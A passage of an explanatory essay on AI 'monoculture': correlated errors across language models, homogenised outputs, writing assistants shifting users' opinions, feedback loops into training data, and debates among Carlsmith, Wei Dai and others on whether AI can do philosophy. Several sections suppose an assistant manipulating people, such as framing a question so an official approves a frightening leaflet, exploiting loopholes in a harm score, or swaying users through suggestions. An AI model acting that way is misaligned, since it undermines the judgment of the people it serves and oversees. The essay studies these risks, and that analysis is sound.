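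A measure of overall welfare also leaves out who bears the mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied whether the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They proposed that this happens more when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. In their experiments, sharing training data did make it worse, but sharing an underlying model had mixed results.

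### Different models, similar mistakes

Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, so an employer that chooses a different model from its competitors may not avoid monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one collection of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

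Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to make the same errors. But so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared.

Random choice is a weak comparison, because examiners write some wrong answers to be tempting. Suppose that one wrong answer to each question attracts 75% of the models that err, and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that erred independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found. This makes it harder to attribute the agreement to shared training. But consulting several models still gives limited protection against error, because models that err often give the same wrong answer, whatever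 the cause.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that measuring excess agreement requires a baseline for how often independent models would agree, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the analyst includes. With some choices, the excess almost disappears.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has the same problem. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. It measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any particular belief about the events. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

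These are questions of fact. Kim and colleagues came closer to a contested concept by having 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a judgment they note is subjective. The models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated. The researchers then simulated 20 employers who advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same people.

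Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job. The results also change when employers have to fill their posts. In a second simulation, 30 employers each hired one of 60 applicants, so half the applicants got a job whatever the employers used. Those hired were happier with their jobs under a single model, because several employers wanted the same people, who could then choose between offers. A single model also helped applicants who couldn't apply widely. Under a single model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely under random choice.

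Classifying writing systems is another related kind of judgment. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) had four models identify the features of 300 scripts, such as whether they record sounds. The models tended to attribute the same features too often, and these tendencies correlated at 0.855 to 0.952 between pairs of models.

### "Time is a river"

Different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, even though these have no correct answer for the models to know. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Answers to the same request from different models had average similarities of 71% to 82%, while answers to unrelated requests scored between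 10% and 20%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other more than answers to different ones. They found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 80% similarity, the original study's main threshold. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the rest is specific to models.

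Schaeffer and colleagues accept that one comparison dominates the answers about time. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of a set of the original answers. But the remaining answers made many other comparisons, including to a pickpocket and a glacier. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested.

A request for a metaphor leaves the choice open, yet models strongly favor rivers, even though anyone who asks for a different metaphor can get one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Metaphors aren't contested concepts, and little depends on which one a model picks. But a request to count the people a flood affects could work the same way, with most models leaving out the unborn until somebody mentions them, though this experiment can't show that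 they do.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, then compared those ratings with ones from reward models and other AI judges. The AI ratings tracked people's average ratings less well where people disagreed with each other. This could matter for a contested word like "harm", because developers use reward models to train assistants. Part of the drop may be a statistical effect, since the averages lie closer together when people are divided, which leaves less variation for a model to predict.

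### Three models and one codebook

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can read the same instruction differently. Koomullil wanted to know how much American charitable grant money went to universities for research. Foundations and charities report each grant on a tax return with a short description of its purpose, such as "General support" or "Cancer research". Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each used the same codebook, word for word, to label 121,070 of these descriptions as "research", "not research" or "unclear". The grants were worth $126.4 billion.

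The models disagreed on 20% of the descriptions, which accounted for 11% of the money. The models and a simpler program that applied fixed rules produced research totals ranging from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. An agency that switched from one model to another could therefore have reported a substantially different figure, even with a detailed written definition.

People disagreed more than the models did. Three readers labelled a sample of 651 descriptions with the same codebook. After adjusting for how he drew the sample, Koomullil estimates that all three people would give the same label to about 45% of the descriptions, though the true figure could be from 30% to 62%. The three models gave the same label to 80%. An organisation that replaced three clerks with three models would probably lose some of the variety in how its clerks read the codebook.

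The models also made some of the same mistakes. The three readers met to discuss the 152 descriptions where they had disagreed about whether the purpose was research, and Koomullil used their final answers as the reference. Claude, Gemini and GPT differed from the reference on 11%, 14% and 13% of the sample. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about 0.2% of the sample (0.11 × 0.14 × 0.13), but they were on 3.8%, or 25 descriptions. For pairs of models, the correlation between errors was 0.38 to 0.45, close to the third row of the table for the 1,000 organisations.

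The number of shared errors rises to between 42 and 70 if we count a single reader's labels, or the majority's, as correct instead of the final answers. But whichever answers count as correct, the models erred together much more often than independent readers would. An agency that accepted a label whenever all three models agreed would accept these errors.

"Research" is only partly a contested concept here. The readers split mostly over descriptions that gave only the name of a field or programme, so they may have disagreed more because information was missing than because they understood "research" differently. They also reached agreement by meeting, which people who disagree about whether a fetus is a person would be unlikely to do. They settled on a unanimous answer for all 152 descriptions, although for 28 the answer was "unclear".

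The study also shows how much a single label can affect within one office. The one-word description "Education" appeared on 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. Every human and machine reader labelled it "not research". If an agency's model had labelled it "research", that one decision could have roughly doubled the total.

### What users pick up

A default can outlast the conversation if the user adopts it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards.

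*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports a later pair of experiments, with 2,582 people in total, that tested other explanations for the shift. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some saw suggestions in favour of testing as they typed, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they began.

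People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. They also shifted more than people who only read the list, so the arguments can't fully explain the effect. The roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion shifted too.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. Their views moved from the opinions they had given weeks earlier towards the assistant's. Telling them about the bias made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

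One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. "Cruel" is a contested concept, so anyone who accepts the suggestion also accepts a reading of the word. But the experiments measured opinions about policies rather than how people apply words, and only the short-term effect is known. The researchers also made the assistants argue for one side, while a default reading of "harm" usually comes without an argument, which could make it less persuasive or harder to notice.

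Search results can have a similar influence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed mock results pages to 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position on publicly debated issues, and moved further when it was at the top of the page rather than in the middle.

People also defer to AI about what they can see for themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the system disagreed, and 0.3% when it agreed. People who defer this often about faces might also defer about contested concepts, such as what counts as distress.

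### Back into the training text

People can pass what they pick up from models back to models through their speech and writing. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined 737,083 hours of podcasts and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. In an accompanying experiment, people's use of words an AI had introduced rose by 36 percentage points.

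The effect on speech may be modest. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate rise in the use of AI-associated words in unscripted speech. It also notes that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have sped up an existing change.

Model output returns to training text more directly when people use models to write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Another estimate is that models substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences. A developer who trains a new model on such text is partly training it on the output of older models.

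All of this evidence is about word choice, and someone can start saying "meticulous" without changing their mind about anything. A more informative study would test whether people who work with an assistant for months begin to apply "harm" or "consent" the way it does.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the loop in which an AI system learns beliefs from people and repeats them back. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate some quantity. Each person makes their own measurements and also consults the system, which learns only from what people tell it. People mistakenly treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said earlier. They therefore count their own beliefs twice, and the system then learns from the resulting beliefs.

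Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's, where 1 means as much as their own. The researchers proved that everyone eventually finds the true value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and that otherwise nobody does. In their simulations above this limit, the group became confident of a false value. With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the left side is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would be enough to trap them.

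Whether a system with millions of users exceeds the limit depends on how much weight it gives to each of them. If it averages their beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the left side reduces to λ₂. The loop then traps people only if they trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. The proof also assumes a true value that people can measure, which nobody can do for personhood. For contested concepts, the relevant risk is that people converge on one reading, whether or not it is false.

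Their simulation used opinions instead of measurements. One hundred copies of a small model held views on four topics from a debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an authority that only summarised what they had said. On all four topics, the copies converged near one end of the range of opinion. Since every participant was the same model, this is weak evidence about people.

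The researchers also examined 837,989 real conversations between users and ChatGPT over a year, and measured how varied the concepts concerning morality, politics or religion were in users' messages. None of the other evidence on feedback is as closely related to contested concepts. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend also turned downward when a new version replaced an old one, as one would expect if each version had learned from recent users.

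The evidence for that explanation is mixed. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures declined after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain what caused the declines. The measures record which subjects people raised, so two users who wrote about consent would look alike even if they disagreed completely about what it is.

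### Prompts and overrides

Each operator can set the default aside. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 organisations write their own definition of the term, each with an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong, and the other 400 rely on the model. The average number of wrong deployments is still 100, but the standard deviation falls from 300 to about 120. In this example, operators who define the term are wrong just as often, but they no longer all make the same mistake.

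This works only if the definitions are independent. Operators might copy a prompt from the same template or ask the model to write the definition, and their deployments would again share a default. Many operators would also have to notice that the term needed defining, which Fox did not.

Differences in wording can keep a default from applying everywhere, even if nobody intends it. In Purushothama and colleagues' study of insurance disputes, models often changed their answers when the question changed slightly, so 1,000 offices that each phrase a request differently won't all get the same reading. This helps prevent every office from making the same mistake, but the protection is arbitrary because each person's result depends on how an official happened to phrase the question.

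Models could also learn how each person they work for uses words. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writers and assistants that influence each other. In that model, a shared assistant can reduce the variety of people's language to a low level, while an assistant that adapts to each writer can preserve it. The mathematical model covers vocabulary and style, but an assistant that remembered what its user meant by "harm" might preserve differences in meaning too.

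A personalised assistant would still adapt to the person giving the instructions. An employer can change how its assistant interprets "qualified", and a hospital can do the same for "harm". An applicant rejected by five employers can't see their prompts, so she can't tell whether each employer chose its own meaning of "qualified" or all five relied on the same default.

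## How much does a wrong default matter in the long run?

If five employers' AI assistants misinterpret "qualified" in the same way, an applicant they all reject may lose months of income. The employers will also hire worse people, so one of them may eventually discover the error. Some researchers expect people to correct most of an obedient AI's mistakes about concepts, as they correct their own. Others expect the mistakes to compound, because people will rely on AI for more decisions, each building on the results of earlier ones.

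### Old concepts, new cases

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends a version of the calmer view in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Carlsmith explains that part of philosophy is working out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases. For example, some philosophers have defined knowledge as justified true belief. But someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief, and hardly anyone would say they know the time. A philosopher then has to change either the definition or the verdict, and keeps adjusting both until they fit.

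AI systems face a similar task when they meet cases unlike their training examples. An assistant may have learned "harmful" from the kinds of decisions people make, then have to apply it to decisions that involve far more information than any person could take in. There may be no objectively correct way to do this. Carlsmith's example is the use of pigs in medical experiments, where different ways of extending the same moral outlook could lead to different answers. People could still want an AI to extend it their way. Carlsmith therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy, and accepts that different humans would do it differently.

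An AI needs both the capability to do this kind of philosophy and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability, though perhaps later than people would like, and worries more about the disposition. A model could write an excellent essay on whether fear is a kind of harm and still sort a hospital's incident reports by the crudest definition of harm. Su and Cardie found a smaller gap between capability and disposition, since most of their models could recognise ambiguous questions but answered them anyway. Training may not easily close the gap, because developers can't check whether fear is a kind of harm against events, as they can with a forecast.

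### Reasons for calm

Yudkowsky once argued that nobody could build even an AI that maximised paperclips, because it would find odd objects that it counted as paperclips and people didn't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand as much optimisation as a given system applies to it. Suppose a definition of "harm" wrongly passes one plan in 1,000 as harmless. An assistant that considers ten ordinary plans has about a 1% chance of meeting one of these. An assistant that searches a million plans will find about 1,000 of them, and will tend to prefer them if it is minimising its harm score. It therefore helps if an assistant treats harm as a limit on its actions, not as a quantity to minimise. Carlsmith notes that limits can cause trouble too, because a system that can't use a forbidden plan may choose the nearest one that the rule doesn't cover.

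He also expects borderline cases to matter less. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, and even if the pattern is alive, it lacks much of what makes other living things valuable. This seems right about vague boundaries but less so about contested concepts. Whether a fetus is a person is doubtful only if one compares several accounts. On Noonan's account, a fetus is clearly a person, and the stakes are as high as they are for an adult.

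Carlsmith points out that people already get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. These errors can do harm without putting civilisation permanently on the wrong path. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise the worst things it could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives. If it is unsure about a harder question, it can often ask.

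The comparison with everyday mistakes is only partly reassuring. People who disagree about the moral status of the fetus make separate decisions and keep arguing, while models from different companies often make the same errors. Asking users what they mean also helps less than it could, because assistants seldom do it. But neither objection shows that an error would last, since a mistake shared by many models can also be easy to notice.

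### When asking changes the answer

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks that AI systems systematically manipulating people could be an irreversible catastrophe, and that people don't understand the concept well enough to say what would count as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric is much harder to judge.

Suppose a county tells its AI assistant to win residents' support for a flood-prevention reservoir without manipulating them. The assistant considers opening its leaflet with a real photograph of a flooded nursery school. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, and the photograph might qualify, because the assistant would be choosing it for the fear it would cause. Others define manipulation as a kind of trickery, but if the danger is real, the residents are right to be afraid. A third view is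 that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, and a photograph hardly seems to be pressure. The county's instruction doesn't specify which definition to use.

Human campaigners can only guess what will persuade a town, but a very capable AI might be able to predict which sentence would persuade each resident. Carlsmith expects such systems to have more power to predict and control people's reactions than advertisers have over customers or parents have over children, so they will constantly face situations that existing customs don't cover.

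He gives three reasons why an AI might not be able to take the obvious step of asking. The situation may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or the way the AI explains the question may determine the answer. Suppose the county's assistant can predict that the official will say yes if it asks, "May I show residents what the reservoir would prevent?" and no if it asks, "May I use a picture of a ruined nursery to frighten people into agreeing?" Both descriptions are accurate, so the assistant determines the answer by choosing which one to use. In doing so, it arguably manipulates the official's decision about what counts as acceptable persuasion.

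The assistant could show the official both descriptions, which would probably be good enough for a leaflet, but it must still decide which comes first and what else to mention. Survey researchers can give different wordings to different groups and compare the results, but the assistant has only one official. If the official has no settled view, the assistant has to help form one, and any help it gives will influence that view.

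Carlsmith would first build AI systems that reliably don't turn against people, then use their help with delicate questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space. Most of those questions can wait for that help, but the question of manipulation can't, because the AI systems that people consult about it will already be in a position to manipulate them.

### Technology ahead of philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, is much less hopeful. His January 2024 post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to hands, which image generators of the time often drew with four or six fingers, although they drew landscapes well. Developers could fix this by taking more photographs of hands, and anyone can see when a hand is wrong. Philosophy has some of the same handicaps, including a shortage of good training text, but not the same remedies.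 Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, there is no explicit theory of what makes it good, and it is hard to tell whether a model is improving. Dai later acknowledged that image generators had become much better at hands, which fits his view that hands were never a very hard problem.

If Dai is right, AI will speed up technology more than it speeds up philosophical understanding, and people will have to make decisions they aren't wise enough to make. He worries, for example, that it may become possible to make a society's values permanent, and that many people would do so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. A commenter replied that people wouldn't hand power to an AI they knew was bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. This assumes they would know the AI was bad at philosophy, but Dai expects developers to make AI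 persuasive and thinks people won't be able to defend themselves against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. He thinks a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy but might not recover from a philosophical error of this kind.

In comments on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he was most optimistic about combining an obedient AI with overseers who cared about getting philosophy right, though he was very unsure. Dai objected that competition would push developers to serve ordinary users, who might care less. He added that a cautious AI would have to ask a great many questions, which could themselves corrupt a person's values. Shah suggested that the AI could help people work out which questions were dangerous before asking any that might be. Dai doubted that an AI would help much with this if people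 had made little progress on understanding the nature of philosophy before building it.

Shah also pointed out that technology already outpaces philosophy, so Dai's argument is about AI only if AI makes the gap grow faster. Shah suspected that AI might even shrink the gap, since humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement, but he called his intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

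How much a wrong default matters depends partly on how one measures the gap between technology and philosophy. Suppose that without AI, technology advances by 3 units a decade and philosophy by 1, so the gap grows by 2. If AI makes both ten times faster, technology advances by 30 and philosophy by 10, so the gap grows by 20, although there is still one unit of philosophy for every three of technology. To keep the gap growing by only 2, AI would have to make philosophy 28 times faster. An equal speed-up is therefore harmful if people need a fixed number of years to absorb new ideas, but makes no difference if they only need enough philosophy for each new invention. Nobody has a unit for philosophical progress, which is one reason the dispute is hard to settle.

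Returning to the subject in a comment under *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai says he thinks human feedback on philosophy is slow and has no trustworthy foundation, and that human graders would be vulnerable to a system far better than they are at producing answers they like. An AI could also seem competent at philosophy while missing important parts of it. If AI systems became better than people at most things but stayed poor at philosophy, it might be too late to stop. He later added that the systems might recognise this weakness and see the need for a pause, but he expected them to lack that ability too.

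One of Dai's objections applies to contested concepts. He argues that people disagree so much about philosophy that a lot of it must be wrong, even within a single tradition. A developer who teaches a model to do philosophy as humans do must therefore either impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by treating "whose philosophy?" as similar to the question of whom an AI should obey. That works for an assistant that has one principal and affects no one else, but it doesn't tell a hospital's assistant whether to use the doctors' idea of harm or the patients'.

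### Would philosophical skill come anyway?

These worries would matter less if any sufficiently intelligent AI turned out to be good at philosophy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks this is a real possibility. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet the general intelligence it gave them lets them do some philosophy. Developers will aim more directly at clear thinking, so they may do better than evolution did. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if AI fell short, it would probably get closer than humans. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent. An AI that began with a mistaken idea of harm could then become more consistent and still be wrong about harm.

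The post describes two plans that don't depend on luck. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best systems grade the next generation, and the process repeats. This works as long as each grader can recognise philosophy better than its own. In the second, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train many AI systems to reason in different ways, test them on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the best performers the questions that can't be checked. But two systems could forecast elections equally well and still disagree about whether a frightened patient has been harmed. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good methods may not be enough if getting ethics right requires the right starting intuitions.

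Both plans assume that skill carries over from one subject to another. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers what would follow if Williamson, a British philosopher, is right that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from each other. On this view, thousands of researchers advance philosophy in small steps, so an AI that could do science should be able to do philosophy too. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. Dai replied that people have formal, though very imperfect, accounts of mathematics and scientific reasoning, but nothing remotely like them for philosophy. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well.

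In another online exchange, two researchers found that they disagreed less once they divided philosophical competence into a weak kind and a strong kind. The weak kind covers questions with empirical answers that nobody can test yet, and the strong kind also covers everything else, including what morality is. The more optimistic researcher expected only the weak kind to develop by default. The other thought even a superintelligent AI that tried to do what people wanted would have a 30% or 40% chance, by default, of being competent enough to avoid a philosophical catastrophe.

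In the case of the county reservoir, whether the official would regret leaving out expected births after learning more is an empirical question of the weak kind, unlike whether those children ought to count. An assistant that only follows instructions mostly needs to answer the first question, which is a reason to expect obedient AI to cope better than an AI that has to decide what is right. But what the official would regret may depend on the order in which they learn the facts, in which case the problem of manipulation returns.

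### Concepts too small for the job

So far, the people giving instructions have at least understood the options. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would have options that human concepts fit badly or not at all. Nobody can give a direct example of something humans can't conceive of, so he imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts.

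In his first story, the humans help in ways ants can appreciate, by building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so when one arrives they can only watch the colonies die. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them in order to kill them. Later humans understand the fungal disease but may only take actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal drug. In the last story, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members disagree about how to do this, and no ant can help them. They end up sending ants into space at close to the speed of light.

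The ants agree about what harm is, but their idea of it covers anteaters and can't include a fungus, so asking them to clarify would be useless. A person's instruction to "avoid harm" could fail in the same way, and none of the definitions people now argue about would fix it.

The analogy exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because people can learn from explanations. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still choose between two drugs after hearing the chances of recovery and the side effects. Conitzer considers the similar reply that humans with enough help could understand whatever matters, but doubts that anyone can be confident of it. He points out that a century of work has given people little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But his argument is only about AI that compares to humans roughly as humans compare to ants. He suspects that many alignment researchers have something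 more modest in mind, and thinks their methods could be valuable for that.

For the more extreme kind of AI, Conitzer suggests alignment may be "philosophy-complete", meaning nobody could do it really well without solving every problem in philosophy. The term comes from computer science, where a fast solution to any one of certain hard problems would give a fast solution to a whole class of others. Computer scientists still find decent approximate answers to such problems, and he doesn't think people should give up on alignment either.

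### When an error lasts

The two sides can both be right about different errors. An error in how an AI reads a concept is more likely to persist if it meets these conditions:

1. It is hard to see. The output looks normal, or the people it wrongs can't complain.
2. Many people share it, so hardly anyone gets a different result that would make them suspicious.
3. It is costly to reverse.
4. It shapes the standards by which people would judge it.

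The fourth condition can arise from good intentions. One worry discussed in an interview about AI and moral reasoning, published by the research organisation Forethought, was that people might select against conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. A developer in 1700 who trained a model to avoid strange moral conclusions could have trained it not to oppose slavery. Rewriting a rule until every interpreter agrees carries a related risk, because it can remove the disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

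A simple calculation shows why the fourth condition matters so much. Suppose that each year there is a 40% chance that someone corrects an error. The chance that it survives ten years is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Even with a 1% chance each year, somebody would almost certainly correct it eventually, after 100 years on average. Now suppose that the error gradually makes people less able to recognise it, so that the chance of correction starts at 40% and halves every year. The chance that nobody ever corrects it is

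(1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × … ≈ 0.39

The first two conditions mainly delay a correction. The fourth can prevent it altogether, and so can the third if the damage can't be undone.

One wrong default could lead hospital assistants to leave frightened patients out of their lists of people harmed. Another could affect millions of people who ask their assistants to help them make decisions without manipulating them. If the assistants count only lies and threats as manipulation, they could still play on a user's fears as long as every statement is true.

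| Condition | Frightened patients | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to see | Partly. The lists look normal, but patients and nurses can complain. | Yes. Users can't see what they would otherwise have decided. |
| Widely shared | Possibly, if many hospitals use similar models | Probably, if a few models advise most people |
| Costly to reverse | No, if the hospital keeps the reports and can sort them again | Often. Users have already moved house, voted or changed their minds. |
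| Shapes its own standards | Only slightly. Patients don't need an assistant to know that they were afraid. | Yes. Users judge the advice with opinions that it helped to form. |

A hospital will probably correct the first error once somebody complains. By then some patients will have gone without an apology, and people may still disagree about whether fear counts as harm, but the hospital can change its definition in an afternoon.

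The second error could last much longer. If developers train the next model on users' ratings, satisfied users will reward the same kind of influence again. Researchers who tested biased writing assistants could detect the influence by comparing users with people who had written alone. Developers could also compare users with people who hadn't received the assistant's advice, and ask the second group whether the advice was manipulative. This will become harder as more people use assistants for everyday decisions, because fewer people will be left for comparison.
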